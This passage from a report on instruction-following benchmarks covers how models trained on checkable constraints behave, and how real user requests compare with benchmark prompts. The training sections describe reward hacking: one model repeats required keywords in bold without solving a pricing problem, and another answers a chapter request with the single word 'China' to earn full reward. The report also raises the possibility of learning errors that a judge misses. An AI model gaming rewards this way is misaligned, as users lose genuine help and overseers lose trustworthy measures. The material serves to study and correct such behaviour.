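Each training prompt combined a request from Tülu 3's training data with up to six constraints. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 types and from IFTrain, a set of 29 new types written for training. A list of known conflicts kept incompatible constraints out of the same prompt. The model generated 16 answers to each prompt, and training favoured those that scored above their average.

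For a prompt with $n$ constraints, the reward is

$$V=\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,m_i\,w_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the checker's reward for constraint $i$, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight. If a pass earns 1 and the multipliers and weights are also 1, an answer that meets three of four constraints gets a reward of 3. The formula contains nothing about the base task.

IFTrain and IFBench overlap, although they are meant to be separate. Both include a constraint, worded almost identically, that requires a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence. IFTrain also has a constraint that requires a palindrome, and IFBench has one that requires ten. The IFBench score of a model trained on IFTrain therefore does not purely measure performance on unseen constraints.

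Here is what IF-RLVR did to the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. In AlpacaEval 2, an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems:

| | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| After IF-RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |

The model got much better at meeting constraints, including new ones, but its general answers got worse. Its maths score barely changed, so the decline didn't affect all its other abilities.

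One failure came from a training-style prompt that asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The prompt also requires at least 972 words, six highlighted passages, the word "interview" five times, and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The trained model kept repeating those five words in bold and never worked out a price.

This is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The "AAA" baseline described earlier exploited the same gap in IFEval, but reinforcement learning searches for such answers and reinforces them.

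Quality also declines in less extreme cases. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* applied IF-RLVR to five setups of small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The quality rating fell by an average of 2.05 points out of 10 on prompts where training turned a fail into a pass, and by 1.26 points on prompts that the models had already passed. Passing the latter prompts didn't require lower quality, so training seems to have made the models more likely to neglect the request in general.

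Gains in constraint scores often failed to carry over to benchmarks that use judges. IF-RLVR raised IFBench scores in all five setups but improved only 14 of 45 results on FollowBench, ComplexBench and AdvancedIF. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu model met every constraint on 58.9% of FollowBench prompts, down from 65.3%.

### Adding quality to the reward

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix this with a reward model, which they used to score the general quality $S$ of each answer. They combined it with the constraint reward $V$ as follows:

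$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. If each constraint is worth 1 point, the quality bonus can outweigh one extra constraint but not two. A good answer that meets three constraints gets 4 points and a useless one that meets four gets 3.5, so training should favor the good answer. But a useless answer that meets five gets 4.5.

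With this reward, the model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, almost as high as before training. Its IFEval score rose only to 86.1 and its IFBench score only to 30, so the fix lost more than half of the IFEval gain and about three quarters of the IFBench gain. Some of that difference may come from other settings, since the researchers trained this version for 1,100 steps with 8 answers per prompt instead of 16.

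*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* proposes a fix called CALIF, which takes less compute and needs no reward model. It uses the original model to measure how likely an answer would be if the prompt contained only the request. A list of bold keywords, for example, is a very unlikely answer to a maths problem, so a low likelihood may indicate reward hacking.

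Rewarding high likelihood directly doesn't work. When the researchers tried it on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, because repetitive text is easy to predict. The quality rating dropped from 3.98 to 1.91. CALIF therefore rewards a range of likelihoods:

1. Before training, the original model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them.
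2. The likelihood of the constrained answer sets the lower limit, and that of the unconstrained answer sets the upper limit.
3. During training, an answer within the range gets a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint.
4. An answer below the range keeps its constraint reward but gets no bonus.
5. An answer above the range gets nothing.

These are the averages over the five setups:

| | IFBench, all constraints met (%) | Quality rating (1–10) |
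|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0 | 4.51 |
| IF-RLVR | 44.9 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6 | 4.59 |

CALIF kept answer quality at its original level but improved IFBench scores less than half as much as IF-RLVR, which is further evidence that much of IF-RLVR's gain came from sacrificing answer quality. CALIF also improved 40 of the 45 results on the three judged benchmarks, so its smaller gain carried over much better.

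### Checking content as well in LIFT-Train

Goldstein and colleagues include the base task in the reward. Like LIFT-Bench, LIFT-Train has content constraints that an LLM judge checks, and a response that only lists keywords would fail most of them.

They trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, on IFTrain and on LIFT-Train for 180 steps each. The table gives scores in per cent, with the change in points:

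| Benchmark | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 (+5.2) | 72.3 (+1.1) |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 (+16.0) | 27.8 (+0.8) |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 (+2.8) | 82.2 (+39.9) |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 (−1.8) | 40.1 (+0.9) |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 (−0.8) | 32.7 (+0.3) |

During training on IFTrain, the median length of the model's answers to a separate set of prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5, and by step 390 it was 18. At that point, 38% of the answers had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

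One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times. The model answered "China" and got the full reward.

The model trained on LIFT-Train showed no such collapse. Its median answer stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and none of its high-scoring answers had fewer than 30 words. But LIFT-Train asks for whole documents, which could discourage one-word answers regardless of the reward. The researchers therefore also trained on a version without outlines and again saw no collapse. Its prompts were closer in form to IFTrain's but still covered different topics.

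The reward for IFTrain in this experiment was also harsher than in the original IF-RLVR. An answer scored 1 if it met every constraint and 1/256 otherwise. That may have encouraged hacking, because a good answer with one small mistake scored almost nothing.

LIFT-Train prevented the collapse but did little for general instruction following. Its gains outside LIFT-Bench ranged from 0.3 to 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. The score drops from IFTrain on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench were also small, so the shrinking answers are stronger evidence of reward hacking than those scores.

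The 39.9-point gain on LIFT-Bench warrants the same scepticism as a high IFEval score. The same program generated the training and test tasks, and the same scoring rule produced both the training reward and the benchmark score. The judge missed more than half of the failures in the human check described earlier, so the model could also have gained points by learning to make errors that the judge doesn't detect. Rescoring the answers with a different judge would show how much of the gain depends on this one.

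## Comparing benchmark prompts with real requests

Researchers or language models wrote most of the requests described so far, including the tenant's. Scores on such requests predict how well a model will serve its users only if those users make similar requests. A builder can check this by comparing the benchmark's constraints with those in a sample of real requests.

### How to check coverage

The comparison takes five steps:

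1. Draw a random sample of real requests from the setting that the score should describe. Include later messages in a conversation and the *system prompt*, which contains a developer's standing instructions to the model.
2. Count the requests without constraints, and split the others into a base task and a list of constraints.
3. Label each constraint by its type, its source (the user or the developer), its scope and the turn in which it appears. Label each request by its composition.
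4. Label the benchmark's prompts in the same way.
5. Compare the two sets, and report which common kinds of constraint the benchmark lacks.

A language model can split requests into atomic constraints, but people need to check the output. Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM*, used GPT-4 to split 302 real requests and had to correct or rewrite 42.4% of the results.

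The 302 requests contained 1,055 constraints, which is enough for a rough comparison. A constraint type that makes up 5% of them has a margin of error of a little over one percentage point. The true margin is somewhat larger because constraints from the same request are not independent.

### What users ask for

The 302 requests form the test set of RealInstruct, which Ferraz and colleagues built from ChatGPT conversations users had shared online. They took the first message of each conversation and removed those that were about code or not in English. They then used a small language model to pick out the requests with constraints, and reviewed some of those by hand.

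One user asked for a holiday-themed Twitter post, with no hashtags, that promotes AI and makes fun of humanity in a funny, mean tone. All four models shown in the example added hashtags, and GPT-4-Turbo added "#NoTagNeeded".

Ferraz and colleagues estimate that 30% of real requests contain constraints, but the true share could be lower. Their classifier flagged 44% of the English requests that didn't involve code, and according to the reviewers' guidelines, the requests they checked had already been flagged. If 30% of the flagged requests had constraints, the overall share would be about 13%, plus any that the classifier missed.

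The 1,055 constraints fall into these types:

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Include something | 26.4% | Points about water safety |
| Do something for every item | 6.4% | Three recommended dishes for each restaurant |
| Tone or style | 5.9% | Write like Taylor Swift |
| Leave something out | 5.3% | No hashtags |
| Audience or role | 4.7% | Simple enough for a five-year-old |
| Add detail | 4.5% | Detailed but easy to understand |
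| Format | 3.7% | Bullet points |
| Number of items | 3.2% | Ten slides |
| Number of words | 2.7% | 100 to 150 words |
| Ten rarer types | 8.4% | Canadian English |
| Unclassified | 28.8% | Pass a test for AI-written text |

Only 6.3% of the 1,055 constraints belong to one of IFEval's 25 types, and 11 of those types never appear. People may still use those 11 types, but given the sample size, each probably makes up less than about 0.3% of constraints in real requests.

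Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) collected a much larger sample of 7,523 requests for *WildIFEval*. They took the requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million conversations recorded between April and August 2023, mostly on the model-comparison site Chatbot Arena. They also used only first messages in English and removed coding and toxic requests. A language model rated how likely each remaining request was to contain constraints, and they kept the 10% rated highest.

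GPT-4o then split the requests into constraints, using a prompt adapted from RealInstruct. Unlike Ferraz and colleagues, the researchers don't report correcting these lists by hand, so some probably contain mistakes. They dropped the few requests with more than eight constraints.

The remaining requests have 3.25 constraints on average, close to RealInstruct's 3.5. The most common constraints specify what to include, avoid or emphasise. Users rarely specify a tone or a role along with a format, although artificial benchmarks can combine these freely.

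Both averages describe only requests with constraints. WildIFEval's selection also favours requests whose constraints are obvious, so it can't show how common constraints are among all requests.

### How models did on real requests

On RealInstruct, GPT-4 met 91.9% of the individual constraints and met every constraint in 78.8% of the requests, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Models often struggled with numbers, prohibitions and long requests with many constraints.

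Lior and colleagues tested 14 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, missed at least one constraint in 25% to 30% of the requests. DeepSeek-V3 was also the judge, but three other judges ranked it first on a subset of 500 requests.

Length constraints were the hardest for these models, and exact word counts caused many of the failures. The models did best on constraints about what to emphasise. As in ComplexIF, models fully met fewer requests as the number of constraints rose, but their constraint rate stayed about the same.

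That result is hard to interpret because real requests with many constraints also differ in other ways. Lior and colleagues noticed that some of the most complex requests were attempts to trick the model into producing toxic or controversial text. Others required specialist knowledge, such as knowledge of Dungeons & Dragons spells. A failure on a long request may therefore be a refusal or a gap in knowledge.

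### Five benchmarks compared with real requests

The following table compares five benchmarks with RealInstruct. InFoBench's count includes questions about the base task.

| | Constraints per prompt | Types | Source | Composition | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 1–3, average 1.5 | 25, all verifiable | Artificial requests and constraints | Flat list | Mostly the whole answer |
| FollowBench | 1–5, average 3 | Five categories, verifiable and soft | Older datasets, with constraints added by models and people | Mostly a flat list | Mostly the whole answer |
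| InFoBench | Average 4.5 | Five categories, verifiable and soft | An older collection and experts | List, with some questions depending on others | Whole answer or one part |
| ComplexBench | Average 4.2 | 19, verifiable and soft | Annotators, who adapted real applications and older benchmarks | And, Chain, Selection and nested | Whole answer, one task or one branch |
| IFBench | 1–2 | 58, all verifiable | Mostly real requests with constraints added by researchers | Flat list | Mostly the whole answer |
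| RealInstruct | Average 3.5 | 22 categories, mostly soft | Users | Not labelled | Whole answer or one part |

In their standard form, all of these benchmarks score one answer to one message, so they don't test whether a model still follows a constraint several messages later.

IFEval differs most from RealInstruct in the number of constraints. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reports that 56.4% of IFEval's prompts have one constraint, 33.1% have two and 10.5% have three. It also finds that giving a model a persona makes it less reliable on constraints that compete with the role. Users ask for roles, but none of IFEval's constraint types covers them.

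InFoBench and ComplexBench come closer to real requests in the number and type of constraints. How the constraints are combined is harder to compare, because neither RealInstruct nor WildIFEval classifies requests by composition. In ComplexBench, 59% of the requests contain a chain or a condition. That may be far more than ordinary users write, or about right for a company's automated prompts.

The benchmarks also differ in language, with RealInstruct and WildIFEval entirely in English and ComplexBench originally in Chinese. Zhou and Shbita report that ComplexBench scores change by 2% to 4% between its Chinese and English versions.

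A builder should fill in such a table from the benchmark's own data, because published comparisons conflict. FollowBench has 820 prompts according to its own paper, 795 according to Ferraz and colleagues, and 1,852 according to Lior and colleagues. Some of these differences may come from different versions or ways of counting.

### Real constraints in long conversations

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) addresses the missing turns. The researchers used a language model to extract constraints on language, style, format or numbers from every user message in the English conversations of LMSYS-Chat-1M, the source of WildIFEval. They left out constraints on content because these were harder to extract and less likely to suit other tasks.

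After removing duplicates and unsafe text, they tested each constraint on 100 tasks with three LLM judges and applied three filters:

| Filter | What every constraint had to satisfy | Example of a rejected constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Widely applicable | Every judge finds that it suits at least 70% of the tasks | Include a Python function definition |
| Not met by default | Every judge finds that at least 70% of answers written without it break it | Answer in proper English |
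| Objective | All judges give the same verdict on at least 70% of the answers | Write a creative response |

This left 1,446 constraints, such as making every response snarky or using no pronouns.

Each filter has a good reason behind it, but together they narrow the sample again. Of the tenant's four constraints, only the word limit would be likely to remain. SEQUOR would leave out the two dates and the ban on mentioning money because they concern content. Politeness would probably fail the second filter because models are usually polite without being asked. Requirements to include something, add detail or emphasise a topic make up 32% of all constraints in RealInstruct, and SEQUOR's categories exclude nearly all requirements of these types.

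The requests paired with these constraints are also artificial. A language model invented a day's activities for each of 200 fictional people and wrote 50 questions that each person might ask. The researchers then inserted randomly chosen constraints into those conversations. IFBench, by contrast, attaches invented constraints to real requests. Neither benchmark keeps a real user's task together with the constraints that user gave.

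SEQUOR has 1,400 conversations, each with 50 user messages. The same 200 sequences of questions appear under seven schedules for introducing constraints, which fall into five groups:

- one constraint at the start;
- three constraints at the start;
- one constraint, replaced every five or ten turns;
- one constraint, with another added every five or ten turns up to a total of three;
- a random mixture of additions and replacements.

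The model answers every message, and a judge checks each answer against all the constraints in force at that point. The score for a turn is therefore an all-pass rate. Canaverde and colleagues tested 11 models. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first and last turns, both on average and for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite:

| Schedule | Average drop | Gemini's drop |
|---|---|---|
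| One constraint | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Added one at a time | 63% | 40% |
| Random mixture | 27% | 9% |

The 63% drop exaggerates the effect of a long conversation, because the first turn has one constraint and the last has three. A fairer comparison starts at turn 11, when models given a new constraint every five turns also have three. From then on, they did worse than when they received all three at the start, so spreading constraints out seems to make them harder to follow.

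Truncation may explain some of the decline. When a conversation became too long for a model, the researchers removed its oldest part, which could include a constraint stated only in the first message. The random mixture avoids this problem because every active constraint appeared within the previous 15 turns, yet average accuracy still fell by 27%.

Replacing a constraint brought accuracy back to roughly its initial level, even late in the conversation, so conversation length alone can't explain the decline. Models can still follow a constraint at turn 41 if the user has just stated it.

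The judge was right on 93.6% of the answers in a separate test. It recognised 98.8% of the answers that broke a constraint, a much better result than judges achieved in IF-RewardBench. But the researchers had told models to break the constraints, and deliberate violations are probably easier to spot than accidental ones, so the judge may miss some subtle failures when scoring SEQUOR.

### Prompts from developers and businesses

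Chat logs show what the public asks a chatbot, but not the instructions that a company gives to a model inside its own software. Those instructions can be much longer.

AdvancedIF, which He and colleagues released in 2025, has 1,645 prompts written by people. Xu and colleagues describe three settings: a single complex request, a conversation with constraints that carry over from earlier turns, and a system prompt with standing instructions. People also wrote the yes/no criteria that an LLM judge checks, an average of six to ten per prompt according to Goldstein and colleagues. Unlike IFEval, the benchmark includes constraints from system prompts and earlier turns, but its writers were composing test prompts, not asking for help with their own work.

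ComplexIF's soft-constraint part roughly shows how well models do on this kind of prompt. Xu and colleagues built it by moving 517 AdvancedIF prompts to new topics and writing new criteria of the same types, with an average of 6.8 criteria per task. Models met 90.6% of the criteria on average, but the share of tasks on which a model met every criterion ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the tasks and the researchers removed those it couldn't solve, so these results are not AdvancedIF scores.

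*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests *agents*, models that carry out tasks by using software tools. Agents often receive long system prompts and detailed descriptions of their tools. *SEIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow instructions, reports that AGENTIF has 707 prompts from 50 real applications, averaging 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints each. The constraints include format requirements, conditions, safety rules and rules for using tools.

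That is more than three times as many constraints as in the average RealInstruct request. If a model satisfies each constraint 95% of the time, the product rule gives it about a 54% chance of satisfying all twelve in a prompt. The actual rate could be higher if failures cluster, as they did in CSE and ComplexIF. A model that seems dependable in a chat could still break at least one constraint in a large share of an agent's tasks.

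*FIREBENCH* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2026) tests instructions that matter when another program has to read a model's answer. Its 2,470 test items cover output formats, collecting customer details in a fixed order, sorting tables, admitting uncertainty, and including or avoiding given content. Of the 11 models tested, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average, 74.0%. GPT-4.1 scored 86.9% on formats but only 32.5% on sorting, so the average is a poor guide for a company that needs only one of these skills. The sorting and uncertainty items also test more than instruction following. The applications are realistic, but many of the questions come from existing benchmarks, and three of the four researchers work at Fireworks AI, which sells access to models.

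*EIFBENCH* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts many tasks into one prompt. Its 1,000 prompts average 8.2 tasks and 74 constraints, with a maximum of 116 constraints. A language model expanded existing texts and dialogues into sets of tasks and added constraints, and people reviewed the results. The design suits workflows in which one task depends on another, but the average prompt has more than 20 times as many constraints as the average WildIFEval request. If failures were independent, a model that met each constraint 99% of the time would meet all 74 in only about 48% of prompts. EIFBENCH is therefore better suited to finding a model's limits than to predicting its performance in ordinary chats.

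### The case for artificial constraints

Artificial constraints are useful even though they differ from those in real requests, because they let a researcher change one thing at a time. Vasileva could measure how performance fell as the number of constraints rose from one to twelve because a program chose the constraints and attached them to similar topics. In WildIFEval, requests with many constraints also tend to contain more attempts to trick the model, so the effect of the number of constraints is harder to isolate.

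Ferraz and colleagues compare choosing between programs and judges to choosing between precision and accuracy in measurement, because programs give repeatable results on unrealistic prompts while judges give noisier results on realistic ones. A developer checking whether a small change to a model improved its control of length may reasonably prefer a program.

An unusual constraint can test a common skill. Few people need a response with exactly 17 sentences, but Lior and colleagues found that models often miss the lengths that real users request. Practice at counting could therefore help models with ordinary requests.

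Ferraz and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that some artificial constraints are needlessly difficult, and that optimising for them could make models worse at real requests. Their experiments with DeCRIM offer some evidence for this. In DeCRIM, a model writes an answer, a critic checks it against a list of constraints, and the model revises it if the critic finds a failure. In the experiments, a separate judge compared the overall quality of the first and last versions.

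With the most accurate critic, the all-pass rate of the small model Mistral 7B rose from 76.8% to 93.7% on RealInstruct and from 60.1% to 80.4% on IFEval. On RealInstruct, the judge preferred the revised answer in 33.3% of cases and the original in 22.2%. On IFEval, it preferred the original more often, in 30.6% of cases compared with 20.4% for the revised answer.

Meeting users' constraints thus tended to improve the answers, while meeting IFEval's tended to make them worse. Ferraz and colleagues attribute this to IFEval's harder and sometimes impossible constraints. The test used one small model and one judge of quality, so it isn't conclusive, but other researchers also found that quality fell when they trained models on IFEval-style checks.

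### Why similar rankings aren't enough

Another argument for artificial constraints is that different benchmarks often rank models similarly. Xu and colleagues compared ComplexIF's verifiable part with IFBench on seven open models and found a rank correlation of 0.82. With only seven models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 0.2 to 0.97. Some agreement is also expected, because that part of ComplexIF takes its constraints from IFBench.

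WildIFEval is a more useful test because its requests and constraints come from users. Its ranking of models correlated with IFEval's, with a Kendall's tau above 0.82. A tau of 0.82 means that two benchmarks rank about 91% of model pairs in the same order.

But WildIFEval's ranking agreed just as well with those of MMLU and GPQA, which test knowledge and reasoning with multiple-choice questions. Neither requires a model to control the length, tone or content of its writing. The agreement may therefore mean only that large, capable models do better on most tests. This is especially likely when some tested models have a thousand times as many parameters as others. The agreement is little help in judging which of two equally capable models follows instructions better.

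Even perfect agreement in ranking wouldn't show how often a model meets real requests. A rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score is cut in half. Something close to this happened in ComplexIF, where each of the seven models scored about half as high as on IFBench.

The two parts of ComplexIF differ even more. Their rankings of 14 models had a correlation of 0.92, but the average all-pass rate was 25.1% on verifiable constraints and about 65% on soft ones. Someone who knew only the pass rate on verifiable constraints would greatly underestimate how often these models satisfied requests about tone, audience or content.

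No fixed adjustment can convert one kind of score into the other. These are the all-pass rates that Ferraz and colleagues report for four models on RealInstruct and IFEval, in per cent:

| Model | RealInstruct | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.8 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 76.8 | 60.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | 69.5 | 53.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 57.6 | 36.0 |

(GPT-4's IFEval score is the loose one from 2023. The smaller models' prompts included a reminder to follow all the constraints.)

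The models rank in the same order in both columns, but GPT-4 scored about the same on the two benchmarks, while Vicuna scored more than 20 points higher on RealInstruct. GPT-4 led Mistral by 19.2 points on IFEval but by only 2.0 on RealInstruct, a difference of about six requests. A company choosing between these two models on the basis of IFEval might pay for the larger one and see little benefit.

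RealInstruct's judge may have made the gap look smaller than it was. A judge that misses failures raises weaker models' scores more, because those models fail more often. Still, the table shows that a builder can't use a ranking on artificial constraints to infer how much models will differ in real use.

To estimate how often a model will satisfy its users, a builder has to run it on a random sample of their requests and check every constraint. With 300 requests and an all-pass rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, before allowing for the judge's mistakes. The builder can reuse the requests collected for the coverage check, but should keep those without constraints in a separate group because answers to them would pass automatically.
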